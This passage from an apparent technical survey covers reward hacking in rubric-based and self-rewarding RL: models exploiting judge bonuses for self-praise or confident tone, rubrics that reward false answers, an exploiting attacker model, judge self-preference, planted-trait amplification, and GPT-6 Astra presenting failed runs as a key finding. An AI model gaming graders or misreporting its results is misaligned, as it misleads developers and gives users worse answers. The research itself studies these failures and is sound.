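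*MatrixReward* gives more weight to criteria on which the responses' scores differ more, and less to criteria that duplicate others. In the constructed table, this part of the weighting would be about 54% for "thorough", 46% for "authoritative" and zero for the other two. The method also mixes in preset weights, but a criterion on which every answer ties cannot influence training, whatever its weight. Once the judge has missed the false claim, "no false fact" is such a criterion, and training rewards length and tone instead.

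### Verdicts that a better judge would reject

Experiments from 2026 contradict the claim that a rubric's separate criteria by themselves protect against reward hacking, in which the training score rises without a matching rise in quality. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey from the same year, makes this claim.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses with the same rubrics, but its verdicts were not used in training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts, while the strong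 judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members judged unmet. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in much the same way.

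Of the 53,447 criteria that were wrongly credited, 36% asked for several things and the response supplied only some of them. In another 35%, the judge inferred something the response had not stated, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a loose match to the topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. With either judge, training led to more mistakes of the same kinds.

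Because a developer may not be able to afford a panel of three frontier judges throughout training, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs only the model and the rubric. The model writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the measure records how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. As this difference shrinks, the model has absorbed more of the rubric. In all four main runs, absorption by this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak judge's score kept rising until the end or very near it. The measure is a promising signal for when to stop training, but it cannot detect a bad rubric, since a model can absorb bad criteria as well as good ones.

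In ordinary training nobody knows the true quality of a response, so it is hard to separate a judge's bias from real improvement. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

where $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ is random noise. They then added a bias they could measure. One judge graded each response normally, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the response contained a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, praise of itself or a particular format. The bonus was large, since Wang and colleagues counted a normal score above 0.5 as success.

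They trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four features on two datasets, and in six of the eight runs the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. The timing depended on how often the feature appeared in good responses early in training. Blessings in medical answers were slightly more common in successful responses than in others, and the model exploited them first. Self-praise was much more common in failures, and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit it on both datasets. If this pattern holds more widely, thoroughness and a confident tone are risky criteria because they often accompany good answers.

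Training with the bonus for self-praise also lowered scores on independent tests. On a benchmark for following instructions, the model scored 31.7% before training, 33.3% after training without the bonus and 23.7% after training with it. On HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 42.8%, 47.4% and 36.1%. The normal judge has biases, so it is only a stand-in for $r_{\text{true}}$, but in each comparison the two training runs differed only in the bonus.

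Several judges together might make fewer exploitable mistakes than one. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the choice of judge alone substantially changes the quality of the trained model, and that a small group of judges can give a better training signal than any single one. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that combining judges' scores failed when a model was trained by self-play against judges that had no reference answers. The model's answers became more convincing without becoming more correct. Judges that all overrate confident prose would all pass a3.

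### What the rubric leaves out

Even a perfect judge would be limited by an imperfect rubric. To measure this problem separately from judge error, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and compared its responses with those of the original model. The three frontier judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

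The trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Training with the strong judge did less harm than training with the weak one, but in every run the judges without a rubric preferred the original model overall. The trained model did best on science questions, where it won 37.6% of the comparisons.

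The makeup of the rubrics suggests a reason. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Under 9% depended on checking that a claim was true or that something undesirable was absent. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should mention but can hardly list every way it might be misleading or bloated. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its responses grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

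This evidence is correlational, and each configuration had only one training run. The judges without a rubric are models, and their preferences may differ from those of patients or doctors. Still, the same models reversed their preference when they judged without the rubric, which is hard to explain unless the rubric omits qualities that affect their judgments.

The model trained with the strong judge kept improving on HealthBench until the end of training. But about 76% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also goes to criteria that reward including something, so a model can score higher by learning to include more material while its answers get worse in other ways.

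### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

As one remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) drops a random share of the rubric's criteria at each training step and computes the reward from the rest. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A shortcut that satisfies only one criterion then works only at steps where that criterion is kept.

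The mathematics gives some support to this intuition. Let $f$ be the share of criteria dropped, and let $\delta_k$ be a response's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the average verdict in its group. The response's advantage, before scaling, is the sum of $w_k \delta_k$ over the criteria that remain. If each criterion drops out independently, the average advantage shrinks by the same factor, $1-f$, for every response, and GRPO's scaling removes that factor. The variance is

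$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

When half the criteria are dropped at random, an advantage of 1 that comes from a single criterion has a variance of 0.25, while the same advantage spread evenly over ten criteria has the same average and a variance of only 0.025. Training therefore gets a steadier signal for broad improvement. Yang and colleagues treat this as motivation and do not claim to have shown that it is the mechanism.

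The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for training Qwen3 models and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to check them on other benchmarks every 20 steps. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from the stronger judge on hard HealthBench prompts rose to 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points. By then, every science response ran to the length limit, and many late responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

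The table gives the stronger judge's scores in per cent. The last three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Subject and model size | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
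| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

In every row, at least one dropout setting beat ordinary training, but dropout only slowed the decline. With half the criteria dropped, the largest model still lost 16.4 points on science after its peak. In all six cases, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have scored higher than continuing with dropout, by ten points or more on science. To find that peak, a developer would need a reliable signal, and the stronger judge costs about twenty times as much per token as the training judge.

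Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues group criteria with similar wording and drop each group as a unit. This further improved the stronger judge's scores at every model size.

They also tested POW3R, which does nearly the opposite by giving more weight to criteria that currently separate the responses. On the medical task its late average was 27.0%, below the 28.2% for no intervention. This is a reason to be cautious about the similar weighting in *MatrixReward*, although the two methods differ and *MatrixReward* scored far above POW3R in its own comparison. Weighting tests by how well they separate programs helped ACES on code, where each pass or fail was objective, but when a judge applies the criteria, the one that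 separates the responses best may be the one the model is learning to game.

Dropout would not fix the constructed example. Removing any one of the four criteria still leaves a3 first or tied for first, because the table contains no verdict against it.

### Rubrics that require a false answer

Sometimes the judge applies the rubric faithfully, but the rubric itself requires something false. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, built 169 tasks in which the question calls for a firm conclusion that the supplied documents cannot support. An honest answer has to say so. For each task, they prepared a certificate that lists what an honest answer must acknowledge and what it must not claim. The model that writes the rubric is given the question and documents but not the certificate.

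One question asked for a single probability, without hedging, that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents reported no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence for hospital patients. A Claude Sonnet model wrote the rubric, which gave full marks on one criterion for the answer 0.0% because no trial existed. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents gave no such probability scored 36. The criterion treated an absence of evidence as evidence of no effect, so it rewarded a wrong answer, as a unit test with a wrong expected value would.

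In the main experiment, Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote an answer to exploit it. A smaller Claude model graded that answer and an honest one, and Opus 5 checked the exploiting answer against the certificate. A rubric failed if the exploiting answer violated the certificate and scored at least as high as the honest one. Across 150 tasks, failure rates for the eleven models that wrote rubrics ranged from 8% to 26%, with the strongest models at the low end.

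Qin and colleagues also selected 45 tasks on which at least two of three earlier rubric writers had failed. Failure rates on these tasks ranged from 36% to 98%, but rubrics that followed the certificates, and so relied on knowledge of what an honest answer looks like, never failed. This shows that reliable rubrics for these tasks are possible, at least against this attacker. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rate on these tasks from 36% to 22% for Opus 5's rubrics and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5's.

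Whether a rubric failed also depended partly on chance. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, and on 27 of the 45 tasks some of them failed while others did not. Comparing several rubrics for the same task might therefore expose a bad one, unless they all make the same mistake.

The exact rates deserve little trust, because they depend heavily on which model checks for violations. In a separate comparison, Qin and colleagues changed only that model and kept the same 45 rubrics, answers and grades. The failure rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 76% with a GPT-5.6 model and 67% with a Gemini model. An attacker that reads the rubric is also a harsher test than ordinary training, in which the model has to learn by trial and error what earns a reward. But reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring answers over thousands of steps, and these rubrics would reward a false answer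 if the search found one.

### The minimax winner

The minimax winner, a concept from game theory, can be used even when no set of scores can represent raters' preferences. Suppose a group of raters prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would have to score higher than itself. The Bradley–Terry model behind DPO assumes that preferences can be represented by scores.

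*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* replaces the scores with a game. Let $P(y,y')$ be 1 if the raters always prefer $y$ to $y'$, −1 if they always prefer $y'$, and 0 if they are evenly split. Two players each choose a policy, a way of producing answers at random, and each tries to have its answers preferred. The minimax winner is the policy with the best result against its worst opponent:

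$$p^* = \arg\max_p \min_q\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p,\;y'\sim q}\big[P(y,y')\big]$$

In the cycle, a policy that always gives A loses every comparison with C. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time breaks even against any opponent, so it is the minimax winner. A minimax winner always exists, and if one answer beats all the others, the winner always gives that answer.

Training two models against each other is often unstable, but this game needs only one. The game is symmetric, since $P(y,y') = -P(y',y)$, so two players that start with the same policy and learn in the same way will always make identical updates. A single model can therefore play against itself. It writes several answers, a judge compares them, and each answer's reward is its win rate. If the learning algorithm's average regret per round tends to zero, the average of the model's successive policies approaches the minimax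 winner, though the latest policy may keep cycling.

The 2024 experiments used small artificial choice problems and simulated robots, not language models. On cyclic preferences, self-play came close to the exact minimax winner, while training with a reward model usually settled on one option. When the preferences contained random errors, self-play did as well as training with a reward model on some tasks and noticeably worse on others, probably because a reward model averages out some of the errors.

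The guarantee applies only to the preference function that the method receives. In the constructed table, a judge that prefers whichever answer meets more criteria will prefer a3 to every other answer, so the minimax winner is the policy that always writes a3. Self-play would find this policy, and the theorem would hold, because no other policy can beat a3 under that judge's preferences. The "worst case" in the definition is taken over all possible opponents and doesn't account for errors by the judge.

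Zhang and colleagues extend the game to rubrics in *Back to Blackwell*. They find that a judge model's preferences are often cyclic when it compares many responses under a whole checklist, and that judging each item separately reduces the cycles without removing them. They therefore look for a policy that does well in the worst case over both opponents and criteria.

This change breaks the symmetry that made self-play work, because the order of play, which makes no difference with a single criterion, can now matter. Suppose one criterion always favours a brief answer and another always favours a thorough one. A player who sees the opponent's policy first can copy it and win half the comparisons on each criterion. If the player has to commit first, the best strategy is to mix the two answers equally, but against an opponent that always writes the brief answer, this wins only 25% of comparisons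 on the first criterion.

Their algorithm, PROSPER, keeps the opponent close to the original model so that the opponent's best reply can be calculated directly. For each prompt, it then finds the criterion on which the model in training does worst and updates the model on it. This produced the 49.2% on Arena-Hard, but the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are true, fell from 68.4% to 66.0%.

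Focusing on the weakest criterion guards against a model that neglects one requirement to excel at another, but not against a3, which never loses a comparison on any criterion according to the judge.

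## When the model grades its own answers

A self-rewarding model writes answers, grades them, and learns from its own grades. Yuan and colleagues introduced this method in 2024. It suits essays and advice because it needs no tests or matching answers, only a model that can grade text.

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the loop in which the model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts, then uses a grading prompt to give each answer up to five points. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected response. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the new model writes and grades the answers in the next round. This is like pairing the program that passes the most tests with the one that passes the fewest, except that the scores come from the model's own judgment instead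 of from running code.

Before the first round of the loop, Wang and colleagues fine-tune the model on 5,000 example answers and 1,871 worked examples of grading. The grading prompt also favors a particular style, since an answer must be clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective to earn the fourth point.

The model's preferences can differ from the developers' in three ways, and each takes different evidence to detect. First, the model may be biased from the start. Suppose it slightly overrates confident answers. It then prefers the padded answer about tomato plants despite its false claim, the next model writes more answers like it, and the bias can grow with every round. To detect this, developers have to track a specific trait across rounds.

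Training may also change the judge, because the model uses the same weights to write and grade answers. Training on advice about tomatoes could alter how the model grades advice about medicine. Developers can measure this by having the old and new models grade the same pairs of answers, then comparing both sets of grades with human ratings.

Or the judge may stay the same while the answers change. A judge that agrees with people about ordinary answers may be wrong about the unusual ones that training produces. Repeating the original test will not reveal this, because it contains only ordinary answers, so someone outside the training loop has to grade the new ones.

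### A guarantee of confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, make the theoretical case for such loops. Their reward is not a grade. It is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives to an answer:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

Putting this reward into the earlier formula for the best model, with the current model as the reference, gives

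$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

(The paper states the aim with $1/\beta$ in place of $\beta$, but its loss function matches the version here.) With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the odds between any two answers. If the model writes the padded tomato answer 60% of the time and a better one 40% of the time, three rounds raise the padded answer's share to 69%, 84% and 96%, the same sharpening that majority votes produce.

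A real round uses a limited number of pairs, $n$, and only approximates this update. Let $y_t^*$ be the answer that the model considers most likely in round $t$. Fu and colleagues measure how unsure the starting model is by

$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y_0^* \mid x)}\right]$$

which is 100 for a model that gives its favourite answer a probability of 1% on every prompt. They prove that if $\kappa_0$ is about as large as $n$, no method can be relied on to succeed in a single round. After $T$ rounds, however, they show that with high probability

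$$F_T \lesssim \frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{cn}} + q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{cn}}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $F_T$ is the share of prompts on which the final model is still unsure of its own favourite answer, giving it a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. On the right, $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its favourite on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up. The theorem assumes that both are above zero, that $\beta$ is small, and that the ideal model is one that training could produce.

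The term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues attribute the success of self-rewarding to this. In their account, early rounds make the model consistent, and more data then steadily improves it regardless of the starting point.

That reading is too generous, because the definition of $c$ includes the starting model, which makes $1/c$ at least as large as $\kappa_0$. The remaining term is therefore at least $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$, the quantity that was supposed to fade. An unsure starting model still weakens the bound, and the effect is very large for long answers. If the model never assigns the next token a probability above 90%, a 200-token answer has a probability below one in a billion.

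The larger limitation is that a model's favourite answer may not be good. A model that always writes the padded tomato answer still satisfies the guarantee. The theory also assumes that all answers have the same length, so it cannot account for the failure that He and colleagues saw with this kind of reward, where their model learned to write very short solutions. It does not cover models that grade with a prompt either, because they can rate an answer highly even if they were unlikely to write it.

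### Rejected answers from an older model

The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. Wang and colleagues began from a defect in the ordinary loop. As the model improves, its worst answers improve too, and the two sides of each pair grow alike. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the gap in quality shrank to about a ninth over four rounds, as scored by GPT-4o-mini. DPO moves the model in the direction

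$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

and this difference approaches zero as the model's internal representations of the two answers converge.

Their remedy, Temporal Self-Rewarding, takes answers from the past and the future. The model from before the first round also writes seven answers, and the lowest-scoring of all fourteen becomes the rejected response. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the best of them outscores the current model's best, it becomes the chosen response. The current model does all the grading and then trains on the improved pairs. Because each round trains two models, Wang and colleagues compare two rounds of their method with four of the ordinary one:

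| Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval, win rate | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 6.0% | 6.3% | 53.0% | 22.0% |
| Ordinary self-rewarding, four rounds | 19.7% | 8.8% | 55.0% | 23.8% |
| Temporal Self-Rewarding, two rounds | 29.4% | 14.6% | 56.3% | 26.2% |

GPT-4o, not the model itself, graded AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. But GPT-4o also helped filter the judge's training data. Wang and colleagues kept a worked grading only if GPT-4o's scores put the answers in the same order as the original ratings, so the model may have learned GPT-4o's preferences and then written answers to match them. Longer answers explain little of the rise, since the win rate corrected for length also rose, from 8.7% to 27.9%. Scores changed far less on the two benchmarks that don't depend on a grader's preferences. The gain on HumanEval is seven problems out of 164.

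Without the future model, four rounds still reached a win rate of 29.1%, so the old rejected answers account for most of the gains. Both methods did better with a separate 13-billion-parameter judge than with self-grading, while a 6-billion-parameter judge did about as well as self-grading. The loop can raise scores, but these experiments don't show any advantage of self-grading over a good outside judge.

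### How a planted trait grows

As a side effect, pairing new answers with old ones can put any trait that distinguishes the new model from the old one, good or bad, on the chosen side. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, trained models on pairs built in nearly this way.

Researchers planted a trait in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone. In each later round, they trained the latest model further with DPO, using its own answers as the chosen ones and the original model's answers as the rejected ones. GPT-4o-mini rated the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. Both of these traits grew stronger over the rounds and became extreme in some runs. The answers usually stayed coherent, though in the mystical runs they broke up into short, repetitive sentences.

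When every round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly held steady or faded. Training by imitation rarely amplified any trait. Roe and colleagues counted 12 cases of amplification in one set of 270 runs on model-written documents.

Continual DPO has been shown to amplify a planted trait, at least in a small model. But a fixed rule always labelled the latest model's answers as preferred, and no model judged them, so the experiment covers only the training half of the self-rewarding loop. For a quirk to grow in the full loop, the model's grades would also have to favour it consistently.

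### Do models favour their own work?

Many judge models favour answers from related models, though the size of the effect varies. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, measures how much more a judge prefers a related model's answers than people do. It then subtracts the same figure for six unrelated judges, so that a preference common to all judge models isn't mistaken for favouritism. The remaining difference was positive for most combinations of judge, related model and grading criterion.

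Using a more capable model does not seem to solve the problem. A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own work and sometimes more biased.

A capable model can also misjudge its own work when there is no rival answer to compare it with. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran at the research group Epoch AI. The length limit was so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

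Part of a judge's bias towards its own answers depends on style. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reworded answers to make it harder for a judge to recognise its own. This made the judge less likely to prefer its own wrong answer to another model's right one. Some bias remained, because a judge can also recognise its answer by the opinion in it. A judge that treats the false claim about fertiliser as true will favour answers that repeat it, whoever wrote them and however they are worded.

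Telling a model to be neutral helps even less. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), such instructions usually did nothing, although the models were choosing among candidates and technologies, not grading answers. Self-preference was only slight in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), where models trained to have different characters scored the same stories differently but barely favoured stories by their own character or model family.

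In ordinary self-rewarding, both answers in a pair come from the same model, so a preference for its own work over other people's cannot decide between them. The preference matters when a pair mixes sources. Temporal Self-Rewarding compares new answers with old ones, and if a developer added better human answers to the candidates, the model might reject them. It would also matter if the model really prefers whatever reads as familiar, because the grades would then favour its most typical answers and the loop would behave much like the one Fu and colleagues analyse. All of these studies measured finished models, so the claim that self-preference grows as a model trains on its own grades is an inference.

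### Training a model to argue about morality

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) ran a self-rewarding loop in *Consistency Is Not Validity* and measured both the judge and the answers. They hoped that a model rewarded for arguing well about moral dilemmas would also learn to judge them well.

The dilemmas came from four novels by Hugo, Austen, Melville and Dostoevsky. A larger model extracted a situation and two conflicting duties from each passage and wrote them as logical statements. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of statements can all be true together, then checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both. This ruled out dilemmas with an easy compromise and left 156 of 185. The solver could not check which duty should prevail, so the judge decided.

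The model being trained was Gemma-4 4B, a small open model from Google. For each dilemma, it wrote eight arguments from each of five assigned positions, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. The same model then compared all 28 pairs in each set of eight, using its current weights, which changed throughout training. It considered 15 aspects of quality, from the relevance of the premises to the tone, but only its overall verdict counted towards the reward.

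Every comparison ran twice, with the arguments in opposite orders. If the verdict changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. To turn the results into a strength $s_i$ for each argument, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties:

$$P(y_i \succ y_j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \nu\, e^{s_j}}, \qquad \nu > 1$$

With $\nu = 2$, for example, two equally strong arguments each win a third of the time and tie otherwise. Each argument's reward was its strength minus a penalty for being longer than the others in its group. In the main run, training adjusted only the visible answer, not the reasoning the model wrote before it.

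### The judge before and after

To test whether the judge was reliable, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave it 15,000 pairs of arguments written and rated by people. The strength of the human preference is the difference between two arguments' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares the small judge before training with a 31-billion-parameter judge that was not used in training. Accuracy is calculated only on pairs where a judge gave the same verdict whichever argument came first.

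| | 4B judge | 31B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, weak human preference (up to 0.25) | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| Accuracy, strong human preference (above 0.75) | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| Accuracy, all decided pairs | 78.5% | 80.4% |
| Pairs left undecided | 33.5% | 10.7% |

Both judges nearly always agreed with people when the human preference was strong, and did little better than chance when it was weak. This is respectable, since people also disagree most about close pairs. But a model's eight arguments about one dilemma may often be close in quality, in which case the verdicts contain little information about what people would prefer. The larger judge was hardly more accurate on the pairs it decided, but the order of the arguments affected it much less.

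Training made the judge less consistent. The share of pairs it left undecided rose from 33.5% to 47.3%, mostly because its verdict depended more often on the order of the answers. On the 6,433 pairs it could decide both before and after training, which were probably the easier ones, its accuracy barely changed (82.4% before and 82.2% after). These results directly measure how the judge drifted as its weights changed, and they show no sign that it began to favor answers that humans reject.

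### Decisive but pliable

The arguments changed more than the judge did. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared answers to the same prompts from the first and second passes through the data and found that "must" and "should" became much more common, while "because" and "though" became rarer. In a dilemma about execution, an early answer gave reasons why a person has dignity, while a later one contained the words "we must move beyond sentimentality". The model had learned a way of speaking rather than a doctrine, since the style spread under all five ethical positions.

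The reward explains much of this. Of all the style features that changed, the use of "must" and "should" was most strongly linked with winning. Answers also grew from 780 to 1,078 words on average, although the reward, after the length penalty, did not favour long ones. The penalty compared each answer with the others in its group, so it had no effect when all eight grew together.

The model was then tested on three benchmarks that differ from its training. *MoralChoice* presents dilemmas with two options, *ELEPHANT* consists of posts from people asking for advice, and *MORABLES* tests whether a model can identify the moral of a fable.

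| Test and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *MoralChoice*: verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| *ELEPHANT*: advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| *ELEPHANT*: model sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| *ELEPHANT*: model accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| *MORABLES*: model picks the right moral | 56.5% | 53.4% |

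The model gave firmer advice and changed its answer less often when the order of the options was swapped. It was still just as likely to side with each party to a conflict when that party told the story. It also accepted the user's account of the situation more often and did slightly worse at understanding fables. A developer who checked only for consistency would have concluded that its moral judgement had improved.

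The figures for indirect advice and framing come from the model's own grades. The 31B judge's grades showed both changes in the same direction but at very different levels. By those grades, even the untrained model accepted the user's framing in 54.3% of replies. The other three measures need no judge, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on either model's grades.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that the decisiveness and the pliability have the same cause. A model rewarded for verdicts learns to reach one, and the easiest premise to build on is the one the user supplied. If someone asks how to deal with a selfish sister, the model can give a firm answer more easily if it doesn't question whether she is selfish. The reward did not penalise accepting a false premise, because the judge compared arguments about dilemmas whose facts were given.

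Some evidence fits this account. Showing the untrained model four well-chosen examples made it even more consistent than training did. Its verdicts changed in 2.1% of cases, and it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts. But De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did not check whether consistency and acceptance of the user's framing rise together during training, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

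The split between consistency and judgement is better established because it appeared again in a run that also trained the model's reasoning and in another that used invented dilemmas instead of literary ones. But each setting had only one run, and every run used the same small model as its own judge. Without a run that used a fixed outside judge, there is no way to tell whether self-grading caused the problem or whether any reward for good argument would have caused it too.

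### Answers that no person has checked

People rated the arguments used to test the judge, but nobody rated the arguments that the model wrote, so the claim that training moves a model towards answers its judge cannot assess is still an inference, though the experiment gives some grounds for it. On human arguments, the small judge's overall verdict agreed most often with its verdict on rhetoric. On the model's arguments, it agreed most often with its verdict on dialectic (how well an argument helps to settle the issue and answers objections) and least often with its verdict on rhetoric. The judge therefore seems to weigh qualities differently on the two kinds of text, so its accuracy on one is weak evidence of its accuracy on the other.

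In their rubric experiments, Mahmoud and colleagues measured this kind of failure with a weak outside judge, which made more mistakes as the model learned to exploit them. The same could happen when a model grades itself, but its grading might also improve along with its answers, and existing measurements do not show which happens.

A judge can keep its agreement with human labels on a benchmark while its preferences on other kinds of prompt move steadily away from them. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* by searching for changes to the wording of the judge's rubric, without changing the judge's weights. Nobody has shown that self-rewarded training causes such a shift, but a stable benchmark score would not rule it out.

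## How much outside information is needed

A developer who lets a model label its own data can still pay for a few trusted labels. These can help with choosing a selection rule, calibrating a judge (correcting its scores for known errors) and detecting drift during training. The three jobs need very different numbers of labels, because picking a good option takes less information than measuring how good it is.

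### The arithmetic of an audit

In an audit, an expert checks a random sample of preference pairs and counts the correct labels. If a share $p$ of all labels is correct and the sample has $n$ pairs, about 95% of samples give a share within

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

of the truth. When 80% of the labels are right, the margins are:

| Pairs audited | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 25 points |
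| 100 | about 8 points |
| 400 | about 4 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. The size of the dataset hardly matters, so an audit of 400 pairs is about as informative for a million pairs as for 10,000.

Even a perfect score on ten pairs is weak evidence that a rule is accurate, since a rule that is right 74% of the time gets all ten right about one time in twenty. Rare mistakes are even harder to find. Minimax selection gave reversed labels to 1.7% of DSTC's pairs, and a random audit of 100 pairs would miss all of them 18% of the time.

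Detecting drift requires at least two audits, each with its own sampling error. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, a developer needs about 290 pairs in each audit.

Careful sampling saves some of this work. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) sorted a model's answers into groups by its stated confidence and sampled each group in proportion to its size. The stated confidence doesn't have to be accurate, because it only sorts the answers. They simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on 8,000 multiple-choice questions, 80.5% of which it had answered correctly. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Taking equal numbers from every group raised the error to 4.6 points, because the groups differed greatly in size.

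### Choosing which labels to trust

Ten labelled problems are enough for DyB4 to choose among 80 settings of its selection rule. A setting can score only from 0 to 10 on them, so many settings must tie, and the winner's score is partly luck. But settings with equal scores may select mostly the same programs, in which case choosing the worse one makes little difference. *ZeroCoder* reports that sets of 50 or 100 problems did no better for its 7B model. Ten labelled problems can therefore help tune a selector, but they are not enough to establish that the labels it produces are accurate.

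DyB4 also benefits from trusted tests, which can grade new programs at every step just by being run. A human verdict on an essay applies only to that essay, so someone has to read each new essay the model writes.

When a model trains on majority votes, trusted answers can help decide which votes to use. In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) track how often the model solves each labelled mathematics problem as training proceeds, and how often its answers to each unlabelled problem match the majority. They then train on the unlabelled problems whose curves look most like those of the labelled ones. A similar curve does not prove that the majority answer is right, since training can also make a wrong majority answer steadily more common.

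A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled problems averaged 42.6% on six benchmarks. The best method without labels reached 38.3% using 45,000 problems. Judging by the reported margins, the 1,000 labelled problems alone gave 39.4%, more than the 45,000 unlabelled ones. Adding unlabelled problems without selecting among them raised the average by only 0.6 points. *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang et al., 2026) also uses a labelled set to judge which self-generated rewards are reliable, and reports that with 10% of the labels it beat fully supervised training.

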